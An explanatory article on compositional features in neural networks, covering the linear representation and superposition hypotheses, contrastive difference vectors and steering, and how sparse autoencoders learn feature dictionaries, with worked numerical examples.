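# Compositional features in neural networks: sparse dictionaries and components shared across contrasts

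## Activation vectors, features and what "compositional" means

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. If features are compositional, each list is a sum of a few parts, each part stands for some property of the input (the text is in French, the picture contains a dog), and many different inputs share the same parts. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, and compositional features would help by reducing an unreadable list of thousands of numbers to a short description. Researchers look for the parts in two main ways. They train a small auxiliary network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the lists from a learned set of parts, or they take two inputs that differ in a known way, subtract one's list from the other's, and study the result.

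### Layers, neurons and directions

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as keeping a running total for each token. The total starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model looks up. Each layer computes something from the current list and adds the result to it, and the model converts the final list into a prediction. Attention layers copy information from one token's position to another's. They alternate with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which transform the list at each position separately. The running total, called the residual stream, equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of entries per position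 in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

An activation vector is the list of numbers a network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Just as two numbers describe an arrow on a sheet of paper, 4,000 numbers describe an arrow in a 4,000-dimensional space, and the same arithmetic applies. Adding two arrows means adding their lists entry by entry. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and summing the products gives the dot product, which measures how far one arrow points along the other and is zero when they are perpendicular.

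In MLP layers, researchers can reasonably hope that each entry of the activation vector has its own meaning, because these layers apply a nonlinear function to every entry separately. This function is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and each such entry is called a neuron. The residual stream has no such function, so an engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the surrounding weights to get a model with different entries but identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for meaningful directions in the residual stream. A property corresponds to a direction if its presence adds roughly the same vector to the activations whatever else the input contains. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to the vector for "queen".

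### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to the whole activation vector:

x = z1·a1 + z2·a2 + ... + zM·aM

Here x is the activation vector, a list of n numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and M is the number of features. Each a is the direction for one feature, also a list of n numbers, and is the same for every input. Each z is a single number, the strength of that feature in the current input, and is zero when the feature is absent. In practice the equality is approximate. For a cheerful French sentence about a dog, the z's for French, dogs and cheerfulness would be positive and nearly all the others would be zero. The notation follows *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026), with small changes.

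Any list of n numbers is a weighted sum of n axis directions, so the equation can always be satisfied. The hypothesis adds that each z must be a property that makes sense on its own, and that only a few z's should be non-zero for any one input. Each z can depend on the input in a very complicated way (recognising a dog is not a linear operation), but the step from the z's to x has to be simple. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah argued that the property of linearity worth defending is that features add and scale. This doesn't require every feature to be a single line, so a continuous concept can occupy a manifold, such as a curve or surface.

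### How many directions fit

A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly.

If two features are represented by arrows of length 1 at right angles on a sheet of paper, a reading taken along one arrow (a dot product) is unaffected by the other. No third arrow on the sheet can be at right angles to both. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through an example with five features, whose arrows are evenly spaced at 72°. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the reading for each is 1.31, because each adds 0.31 to the other's reading. The readings for the three absent features are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the network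 ends up with the right two features at slightly inflated strengths. When features 1 and 3 are present instead, their sum is a short arrow lying exactly along arrow 2, so the reading is 0.62 for the absent feature 2 but only 0.19 for each of the two present features. This effect of features on each other's readings is called interference. It is tolerable only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, so that bad combinations are rare.

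Two-dimensional pictures make superposition look worse than it is. The dot product of two random arrows of length 1 in n dimensions is a sum of n small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of around 1/√n. That is 0.7 in two dimensions, 0.04 in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 (an OpenAI model from 2019), and 0.01 in 8,192 dimensions, where two random arrows are typically within about a degree of perpendicular. Levine notes that the number of directions that can fit while every overlap stays below a fixed limit grows exponentially with n. A LessWrong post, *how much superposition is there*, measures this by averaging each direction's largest overlap with any other. By that measure, ten trillion random directions in 8,192 dimensions overlap less than 100,000 directions in 768. Choosing the directions carefully instead of at random barely reduces the overlap.

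Even if the space has room for every feature's direction, interference accumulates as more features are present at once. If k features are present, classical results from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) show that a width proportional to k, times a logarithmic factor, is enough to recover them. But this recovery requires solving an optimisation problem, and a network's next layer can't carry out such an elaborate procedure. Garg and colleagues proved that if a single fixed dot product has to recover each feature, the necessary width grows almost as fast as k². Doubling the number of features present at once then nearly quadruples the dimensions needed. They therefore treat "stored linearly" and "readable linearly" as separate hypotheses, which earlier work had often conflated.

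*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and one decoder can still read each of them to a stated accuracy. A neuron that responds to two unrelated things is not enough to meet this definition, because two perpendicular feature directions rotated 45° from the neurons' axes would produce the same response without overlapping. Researchers disagree about how much superposition trained networks contain. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it only in the residual stream.

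### Where the ideas come from

The oldest of these ideas is the distributed representation, in which a pattern across many units represents a concept and each unit takes part in many patterns. Geoffrey Hinton, James McClelland, David Rumelhart and others developed it in the 1980s as an alternative to the simplest theory of a neural network, which is that single neurons correspond to interpretable variables. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) calls that simplest theory the local representation hypothesis. In 1990 Paul Smolensky formalized one version of the distributed representation, in which the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and B.

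Sparse coding came from neuroscience. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that if one learns a vocabulary for patches of natural photographs, with each patch using only a few items, the items come to resemble the edge-like patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Others later applied the method to word embeddings. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2015 experiment by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the raw entries of the embeddings, and 71% when the groups came from sparse codes.

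Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) brought these ideas into current interpretability with *Toy Models of Superposition*, from the AI company Anthropic. They trained tiny networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. The experiment established that ordinary training can produce superposition, but it could not show that language is made of separable parts, because the researchers built their data from independent features. They also said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

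### A hundred codes or twenty parts

The equation doesn't determine what the parts are, so composition is a separate question from superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains the difference with an example of coloured shapes taken from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Given ten colours and ten shapes, a network could have a separate direction for each of the 100 combinations, such as red circles. Or it could have ten directions for colours and ten for shapes, and represent a red circle by adding the directions for red and circle. Both schemes satisfy the linear representation hypothesis, but only the second is compositional, in the sense that its parts recur in many inputs and make the same contribution in each.

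The compositional scheme needs only one new direction to add an eleventh colour, compared with ten under the other scheme. Reuse is probably the larger benefit, because whatever the later layers learn to do with "red" from red circles also applies to red squares. If the training data contained no purple triangle, a network with shared parts would still have the directions it needs to represent one, provided that purple things and triangles each appeared separately, whereas a network with separate codes would have no code for it.

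Having two parts present for every object causes more interference than using one code at a time, because each part can disturb the reading of the other. Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same space. Seven on-off neurons have 128 patterns, enough to give each of the 100 coloured shapes its own arbitrary pattern, but in general no dot product will then pick out "red". Features that combine freely need about one neuron each. Real features are somewhere in between. Most are absent most of the time, and many exclude each other (a shape has one colour), so the combinations that never occur leave room for some overlap.

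The other drawback of the compositional scheme is that it doesn't record which features belong to the same object. When the input contains a red circle and a blue square, the sum is red + circle + blue + square, which is also the sum for a red square and a blue circle. With 100 separate codes, the two scenes stay distinct. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) connects this ambiguity to the binding problem in neuroscience. Adding features together also limits what a single later neuron can select. Under the compositional scheme, no dot product can be high for black circles and white triangles but low for black triangles and white circles, because the two pairs of dot products must have equal totals.

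It is hard to tell from outside which scheme a network uses. A linear probe is a dot product that a researcher fits to detect a property. A probe for "red" would succeed perfectly on the network with 100 separate codes, even though that network has no part for red, because the probe only has to respond to all ten directions for combinations that include red.

### Four claims

When researchers call a network's representations compositional, they may mean that activation vectors are sums of parts, that different inputs share those parts, that a method can recover the parts from unseen combinations, or that the parts' effects on behaviour add up. Each claim needs its own test, but people often cite evidence for one as support for another.

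The residual stream is always a sum of layer outputs, but a layer's output is not a feature, so this doesn't show that features add. Klindt and colleagues ran a more relevant test by feeding a vision network pictures of an elephant, of a pink ball, and of both together. The vectors for the first two pictures added up to something close to the vector for the third. Over ten further examples, the similarity clearly exceeded a baseline from the single pictures (p < 10⁻⁵), and the raw pixels showed no such effect. This is decent evidence of additivity, though it comes from few examples and the similarity measure ignores vector length. However, a network with one code per coloured object would also pass this test, so the result doesn't show that the network represents colour and object separately.

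Testing whether inputs share a component requires a different comparison. Klindt and colleagues also subtracted the vector for a ball from the vector for a pink ball, added the difference to the vector for an elephant, and got close to the vector for a pink elephant. If the network used separate codes for pink balls and pink elephants, there would be no reason to expect this result. But this is one analogy, which they describe as a local example. Showing that the component is shared would require finding the same difference across many pairs of inputs.

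The compressed-sensing theorems cover every sufficiently sparse combination of features, familiar or not, but they assume that the directions are known. In a trained network, someone has to learn the directions from examples, and if red only ever appeared on circles in those examples, a single "red circle" part fits the data just as well as two separate parts. Shi and colleagues therefore separate reading a feature's value from identifying its direction, since reading can succeed even where identification is impossible. Evidence for recovery in new combinations would have to come from a test on combinations held out from the examples, preferably with artificial data whose true parts the experimenter knows.

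None of this implies that effects on behaviour are additive. The layers after x are nonlinear, so adding the directions for "French" and "formal" at once may not produce both of the changes they produce separately. A feature may also be perfectly decodable yet play no role in the output, which is why Shi and colleagues put causal use and decoding on separate levels in their scale of six kinds of claim. Only interventions can test these effects, by changing one part, then another, then both, and comparing the outputs.

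## Components shared by contrasting pairs of inputs

The simplest test for a shared component is to take many pairs of inputs that differ in the same respect, subtract the activation vectors within each pair, and check whether the differences match. If they do, that difference is a contrastive component. The subtraction is easy, but it is hard to choose the pairs and to decide how similar two differences must be to count as the same.

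### Word analogies

Researchers first ran this test on word embeddings, where Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found the king-and-queen regularity in 2013. Analogy questions became the standard way to score such regularities. To complete "debug is to debugging as scream is to ...", a program computes debugging − debug + scream and returns the word whose vector is closest in direction to the result.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, showed that a high score is poor evidence of constant differences. Most studies barred the program from answering with any of the three words in the question. When Linzen lifted the ban, the nearest word was the third question word ("scream") in 93% of cases and the second ("debugging") in another 5%. With the ban in place, a program can answer correctly just because "screaming" is the nearest remaining neighbour of "scream".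 For plurals, ignoring the first two words and answering with the third word's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, and reversing the direction of the difference was still right 45% of the time. Over all the categories, the standard analogy method scored 60%, against about 24% for the nearest neighbour, so the differences did contribute something.

The scores also depend heavily on the questions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that one popular set of embeddings, GloVe, scored 75% on the usual questions and under 30% on a larger and more varied set. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, traced the trouble to the differences themselves, which are not similar enough to support the arithmetic, and proposed measuring their similarity directly. *Analogies Explained* (2019) gives a statistical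 reason for the partial success: the sum lands near "queen" to the extent that "man" and "queen" together paraphrase "king" and "woman". (Role binding, which comes up later, offers another derivation.)

### A two-by-two example

Comparing differences directly takes at least four inputs, in which two properties vary independently. Suppose a network with a two-entry activation vector represents a red square as (3, 2), a red circle as (3, 0), a blue square as (1, 2) and a blue circle as (1, 0). Red minus blue is (2, 0) for both shapes, and square minus circle is (0, 2) for both colours. The four points form an exact parallelogram, and each equals their average, (2, 1), plus or minus a colour component, (1, 0), and plus or minus a shape component, (0, 1).

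Now move the blue circle to (1.4, 0). Red minus blue is still (2, 0) for squares but only (1.6, 0) for circles, so no single colour component fits both. The best compromise is half the average difference, which is (0.9, 0). The same calculation gives (−0.1, 1) for shape, and the overall average is now (2.1, 1). Adding these up almost reproduces the four vectors:

| Input | Actual vector | Average + colour + shape | Left over |
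|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (3, 2) | (2.9, 2) | (0.1, 0) |
| Red circle | (3, 0) | (3.1, 0) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 2) | (1.1, 2) | (−0.1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (1.4, 0) | (1.3, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

Statisticians call the remainder the interaction. It depends on the combination of colour and shape, and no choice of separate colour and shape components can account for it. Here its length is 0.1, a ninth that of the colour component.

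A network could instead have a separate code for each combination, such as four perpendicular vectors of length 1. Red minus blue for squares is then perpendicular to red minus blue for circles, and the interaction and the colour component both have length ½. Dividing the interaction's length by the colour component's length therefore gives a rough scale, from 0 for a fully shared component to about 1 for unrelated codes.

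### Averaging over many pairs

With N pairs, the usual estimate of a contrastive component is the mean difference:

v = (1/N) · [(x1⁺ − x1⁻) + (x2⁺ − x2⁻) + ... + (xN⁺ − xN⁻)]

Here x1⁺ is the activation vector for the member of pair 1 that has the property, and x1⁻ is the vector for the member that lacks it. Subtracting the mean of all the x⁻ from the mean of all the x⁺ gives the same v. This mean difference is the most common way to compute a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, prefer to subtract pair by pair so that they can inspect each pair.

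The formula produces a vector even if the pairs share nothing. Suppose a network had unrelated, perpendicular codes for ten red things and their ten blue counterparts. The mean difference would still separate red from blue, and each pair's difference would have a cosine of 0.32 (1/√10) with it, because that pair was included in the average. (The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1.) The cosine with the average of the other nine pairs would be zero, so a fair test of sharing has to compare each pair's difference with an average that excludes that pair.

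Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) ran such a test in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, after defining pairs precisely. They define a concept as anything about the output, such as its language, that can change while everything else stays the same. A concept is specified by counterfactual pairs, like "king" and "queen", whose members differ only in that concept. It has a linear representation if the difference between the two members' vectors is, for every pair, a positive multiple of one vector, so the differences can vary in length but must share a direction. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male/female and English/French are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English/French and English/Russian are not.

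Park et al. (2023) tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from Meta, using pairs of words that differ in one concept. They compared the vectors that the model matches against its final activation vector to score each possible next word. For 26 of the concepts, the difference between the two vectors in a left-out pair aligned with the mean difference of the other pairs much more than the differences between random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. They also built a steering vector from the gender pairs and added it to the model's final activation vector after "Long live the", which made "queen" the most likely next word. In a similar test, adding the gender vector did not change the odds of "King" against "king", as expected if gender and capitalisation are separate.

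This is much better evidence for shared components than analogy scores are, although random word pairs are a weak baseline. The evidence is also limited to the model's last step. Lee and colleagues stress that the theory behind the test does not cover intermediate layers, where most people build steering vectors.

Park and colleagues also reported that separable concepts are nearly perpendicular, but this finding is less certain. The model's predictions depend only on dot products between word vectors and the final activation vector. Stretching the word vectors in some directions and shrinking the activation vectors to compensate would therefore change the angles between concepts without changing the predictions. Park and colleagues had to choose how to measure angles, and they used a measure designed to make separable concepts perpendicular. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation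 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that any claim about cosines requires such a choice, while a mean difference does not. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objects that the reported perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, which is unsurprising because random directions in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular.

### Composites as sums

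*Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the vector for a composite such as red spheres is a weighted sum of the vectors for its parts in CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and captions in one space. The test used pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes. The paper represented each colour, each shape and each of the nine combinations by the mean vector of the pictures showing it. Colour vectors were roughly perpendicular to shape vectors, but not to each other. A linear model could pick out the red spheres almost perfectly using only how far each picture's vector pointed along "red" and along "sphere". On a scale where 1 is perfect, the same procedure scored 0.81 for the colour and size of birds (random directions scored 0.45) and 0.63 for the topic and truth of written statements (random directions scored 0.46).

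Stein and colleagues conclude that composite concepts are approximately sums of base concepts when the base concepts come from different attributes and have near-perpendicular vectors. For example, a colour combines with a shape in this way, but not with another colour. The conclusion may well be right, but a network with a separate code for each combination could produce much of the evidence. Their theorem about perpendicularity assumes that the vectors for the combinations are random draws, which describes separate codes fairly well. After the overall average is subtracted, the vectors of equally common colours add up to zero, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other. Only red spheres would score high on both "red" and "sphere" under either scheme. The length of the interaction would distinguish the two schemes.

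Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, come closer to measuring that. They tested how well a sum of one component per concept fits the image vectors of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models. The fit was partial, and the components for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. Models with a better fit did better on unseen combinations of concepts. They also proved that, under idealised training conditions, the vectors must be sums of perpendicular parts if linear classifiers trained on a subset of the combinations work consistently on all of them.

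### Why one contrast seldom isolates one concept

Subtracting two vectors gives the total of everything that differs between the inputs. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which an age direction built from prompts about young women and old men makes a person more male as well as older. Paired sentences can differ in many more unintended ways. Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing.

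Averaging partly cancels accidental differences, because they point in different directions, but it doesn't remove a difference that recurs across the pairs. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* by deliberately adding a confound. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from example texts, subtracting the average over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. In one version, about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the direction for that topic, and their steering score fell by 46%. Removing the topic direction raised the score above its original level, so the vectors still contained the concept.

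The task itself can also introduce a confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors meant to capture logical reasoning, built by contrasting a model's successes with its failures. When the failures are mostly on questions with one particular answer, the vector largely encodes a preference for the other answer.

The obvious remedy is to match the pairs more closely. To separate "bank" from "treasury", Wang and colleagues ask a model to guess a word from a list of clues. Both words' lists contain "money" and "finance", and they differ only in clues such as "teller" and "bonds". The researchers discard about three quarters of the lists for leaked answers, unequal lengths and similar faults. They then averaged the vectors leading from "treasury", "lender" and "brokerage" to "bank". The average also worked from "mortgage",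 which they had not used to build it. This is modest evidence that the more closely matched pairs share a component.

### Splitting a mixed contrast into named axes

Even a closely matched pair can mix several concepts. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) examines the difference vector between "The hot dog was" and "The cold dog was" in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Tuomi multiplies this vector by the matrix that converts the model's final activation vector into next-word scores, then lists the top words. In the middle layers, either prompt alone gives filler such as "not" and "more". Hot minus cold gives "delicious" and "flavor", while cold minus hot gives "grooming" and "breeds", so the pair differs in more than edibility.

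Tuomi then names the axes that might be involved and builds each from separate examples. Edibility is the mean for foods such as steak and burger minus the mean for objects such as rocks and chairs. Petness is the mean for animals such as puppies and kittens minus the mean for the same objects. Temperature is "hot" minus "cold" before nouns such as soup and coffee. At layer 20, the original difference has a large component along each axis: +21 for edibility, −20 for petness and +15 for temperature.

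To test which of these matter, Tuomi shifts the cold-dog activations towards the hot-dog ones along one axis at a time and measures how much of the probability on food and animal words goes to food. Shifting by the full difference raises this share from 0 to 1.00. Edibility alone brings it to 0.03, petness to 0.01 and temperature to 0.00, but edibility and petness together bring it to 0.98. Adding temperature to those two changes almost nothing. Temperature is therefore a sizeable part of the difference but has almost no effect on this prediction, which inspecting the vector alone would not reveal.

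This result comes from one pair of prompts in one model. The axes overlap somewhat (cosine 0.37), and Tuomi acknowledges that an intervention can have the expected effect without acting through the model's normal mechanism. The method also works only for axes that someone thinks of in advance. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) addresses this by training a sparse autoencoder on many differences.

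When the intended axis is known, subtracting several baselines and averaging the differences takes less work. Tuomi contrasts "hot dog" with cold, angry, old, pet and stray dogs, so that anger, age and so on mostly cancel while edibility remains. The pairwise cosines between the five differences are 0.72 to 0.84. These values overstate the agreement, because all five differences contain the same "hot dog" vector, which would give a cosine of about 0.5 even if the baselines were unrelated. Averaging improved the readings in a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, where the best food word at "dog" rose from rank 17 to rank 3.

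Even a trivial mismatch between paired prompts can produce a large difference vector. Changing "The" to "the" at the start of a prompt produces one with a length of about 40 at layer 20, compared with 68 for the whole hot-dog contrast. Tuomi attributes the size to the word's position, because the first token of a text has unusually large activations.

Comparing differences can also show that an expected component is absent. Tuomi took four adjectives (cold, sharp, bright and heavy) and subtracted the model's representations of their literal uses from those of their metaphorical uses. For each word, the difference was fairly stable from sentence to sentence. If the model had a general component for figurative language, the differences would also have been similar across words. Those for "cold" and "heavy", which both describe moods, had a cosine of 0.58, but the difference for "bright", which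 describes intelligence, was close to perpendicular to the other three. When the model was describing the tone of a sharp review, pushing it towards the literal sense of "cold" made it continue with "below zero". A general literal/figurative component would have made it write about blades instead. In this small sample, metaphor doesn't correspond to a component shared by all four words.

### Similar differences with dissimilar effects

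In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from the same observation, that a difference vector is a weighted sum of several overlapping concept directions. They use it to explain why steering works on some inputs and fails on others. The ideal steering direction for a prompt, which they call its axis, is the activation vector for a version of the prompt that expresses the target concept minus the activation vector for the original. Each concept in the sum has a component along the axis and a component perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular components cancel exactly.

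A practical steering vector comes from other prompts, so it deviates from this axis and upsets the balance. The target concept appears sooner if the deviation mostly favours it, and late or never if the deviation mostly favours other concepts. Gao and colleagues picture the deviations in a plane at right angles to the axis, with favourable and unfavourable sectors, which is why they use a cylinder. Since there are more concepts than dimensions, many mixtures of concepts add up to the same difference, so the favourable sectors can't be identified from the difference.

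The experiments cover 100 concepts in two models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2 7B. As predicted, shrinking the sideways part of a steering vector kept the output coherent at higher steering strengths, but the concept also took stronger steering to appear. The experiments also compared pairs of prompts to test whether similar difference vectors meant that the concept appeared at similar steering strengths. In Gemma, the correlation was close to zero (−0.03).

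The evidence for a cylinder in particular seems thin. The sideways parts of any vector sum cancel, and steering could be erratic for many other reasons that also fit a correlation of zero. But the zero correlation matters for the search for shared components, because it suggests that the same steering can affect two inputs differently even when their contrastive components are nearly the same.

### Concepts that support both sides

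Subtraction removes what two inputs share, so a difference vector can't show which concepts the network used for both. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, recover this information for an image classifier by subtracting class scores at the output instead. In their example, the network distinguishes beagles from English foxhounds. They factor its activations on beagle pictures into ten concepts, each a direction with non-negative strengths. They then subtract the network's score for "English foxhound" from its score for "beagle" and calculate how much each concept contributes to this margin as its strength rises from zero to its actual value in the picture.

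The margin is the difference between two scores, so each contribution splits into an effect on the beagle score and an effect on the foxhound score. Some concepts raise both scores, and their effects largely cancel. Others affect mainly one score, or raise one while lowering the other. Beagles and foxhounds share a lot of generic hound evidence, which probably helps to explain why the network often confuses them. One of the ten beagle concepts favours the foxhound on balance. Another matters a lot for recognising beagles in general but does little to separate them from foxhounds. That concept contributes more to the margin between the beagle and the Rhodesian ridgeback, a breed the network rarely mistakes for a beagle, and several others raise the beagle score while barely changing the ridgeback's.

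Visser and colleagues checked the rankings on 202 pairs of classes by deleting the two top-ranked concepts from the activations. This moved the margin in the predicted direction more than deleting random concepts did. For concepts that favour the rival class, it also worked better than choosing concepts by ordinary importance. They caution that the factoring loses information, so the order and sign of the contributions are more reliable than their sizes. Each class has its own ten concepts, so the method can't yet show whether the concept that separates beagles from foxhounds also separates other pairs of breeds. Testing that would require a single dictionary covering all the classes.

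## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single dictionary for everything a network processes at one layer, without anyone choosing pairs or naming concepts in advance. It trains only on activation vectors and learns to rebuild each one from a few atoms. Training doesn't take meaning into account, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent stands for and whether it reflects something the network learned.

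### The training loop

Researchers run the network on a large body of text and save its activation vectors at one layer. For each vector x, the SAE's encoder calculates a strength for every latent:

zi = ReLU(ei·x + ci)

Here ei is a list of n numbers, the same length as x, so ei·x is a dot product. The bias ci is a single number, usually negative, so that small readings caused by interference end up at zero. The decoder then adds up the atoms in proportion to their strengths:

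x̂ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + ... + zm·dm + b

The result x̂ is the reconstruction, di is the atom that belongs to latent i, and b is a constant vector. The number of latents, m, is usually many times n. The z's make up the sparse code. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that brought the method wide attention, trained their SAEs to minimise this loss:

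loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(z1 + z2 + ... + zm)

The first term of the loss is the squared length of the error. The second, called the L1 penalty, is λ times the total strength of the latents. For each batch of vectors, an optimiser changes every e, c, d and b slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, while the network under study stays fixed.

Without the penalty, an SAE with enough latents could reconstruct every vector perfectly from arbitrary axes. The atoms also need a fixed length, normally 1. Otherwise training could halve every z and double every d, which would cut the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

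The encoder deliberately uses a simple method, one dot product per latent, even though better algorithms exist for finding a sparse code. Bricken and colleagues tried several of these, but worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself can't access. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP layers.

During training, some latents stop responding to any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset the encoder weights of these dead latents to match vectors that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary they studied most closely were dead at the end of training.

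### A forward pass with three atoms

Suppose the activation vectors have two entries and the SAE has three atoms. Let b be zero, every bias −0.1, and λ 0.1. The input is x = (1.4, 0.8), which is exactly 2·d1 + 1·d2.

| Latent | Atom d | Encoder direction e | e·x | Strength z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.75) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.25) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0, −1.25) | −1.0 | 0 |

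The reconstruction is 1.9·(1, 0) + 0.9·(−0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.72). It misses x by (0.04, 0.08), which has a squared length of 0.008. The penalty is 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28, so the loss is 0.288.

The encoder directions differ from the atoms because atom 2 points partly away from atom 1. Dot products with the atoms would give 1.4 for latent 1 and −0.2 for latent 2, so the SAE would miss latent 2. The encoder directions correct this, but they still give wrong values for some other pairs. For the input 2·d1 + 1·d3, they give 0.8 for latent 1 instead of 2. Training can only find a compromise that suits combinations common in the data. This is a small example of the limit on fixed dot products that Garg and colleagues proved.

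### Shrinkage, and variants that avoid it

If the biases in the example were zero, the SAE would rebuild x exactly, but its loss would be 0.300 instead of 0.288, because the L1 penalty gives a slightly wrong reconstruction a lower loss than the exact one. For a single active latent whose correct strength is s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = s − λ/2. So the strength comes out too low by λ/2 however large s is, and a latent whose correct strength is below λ/2 is set to zero. This effect is called shrinkage, and raising λ to get a sparser code makes it worse.

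Later variants keep the same decoder but change how the encoder selects latents. Instead of using an L1 penalty, a TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings for each input and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2 and no biases, it would rebuild the example exactly.

TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, however simple the input is. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per input across a batch. Suppose a batch contains the example input, with readings of 2.0 and 1.0, and a second input, (0.3, 0), whose only positive reading is 0.3. With k = 1, TopK keeps the largest reading from each input, 2.0 and 0.3. BatchTopK keeps the two largest readings in the batch, 2.0 and 1.0, which leaves the second input with no active latents.

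JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A reading above the threshold passes through unchanged and one below it becomes zero. The loss charges for the number of active latents (the L0 penalty), so there is no reward for making an active latent weaker. The drawback is that moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing and occasionally switches a latent on or off, so training has to use an approximate gradient. Gated SAEs address the same problem by using one pathway to decide whether a latent is active and another to decide how strongly. (Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, address a different problem, feature splitting and absorption.)

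### From 4,096 latents to millions

Bricken and colleagues studied a very small model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP layer. One of those neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and found latents that responded to much narrower categories, such as Arabic script and DNA sequences.

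To measure how much of the layer a dictionary captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checked how much worse the model's predictions became. With 4,096 latents, the predictions worsened by 21% as much as when the activations were replaced with zeros, so the SAE recovered 79% of what the layer contributes. The largest SAE recovered 94.5%. They advise interpreting these percentages with caution, since the remainder may consist of a very large number of rare features.

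In 2024, Anthropic trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained one with 16 million on GPT-4. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that an SAE's error follows a power law in the number of latents and the amount of training data. It adds that fully separating the activations of the largest models may take tens to hundreds of millions of latents.

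Open releases have mostly focused on covering more of the model instead. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a set of JumpReLU SAEs for the chat versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. In the two smaller models, the set covers the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output at every layer. Each dictionary has about 16,000 or 65,000 atoms, with a target of 80 or 160 active per token, so the millions of features in the title are a total across many dictionaries.

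The usual measure of reconstruction quality is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than guessing the average vector. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.85 for a JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance can miss errors that affect the network's output. In the Qwen3 set, raising the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance, but the model generally predicted text better from the reconstructions.

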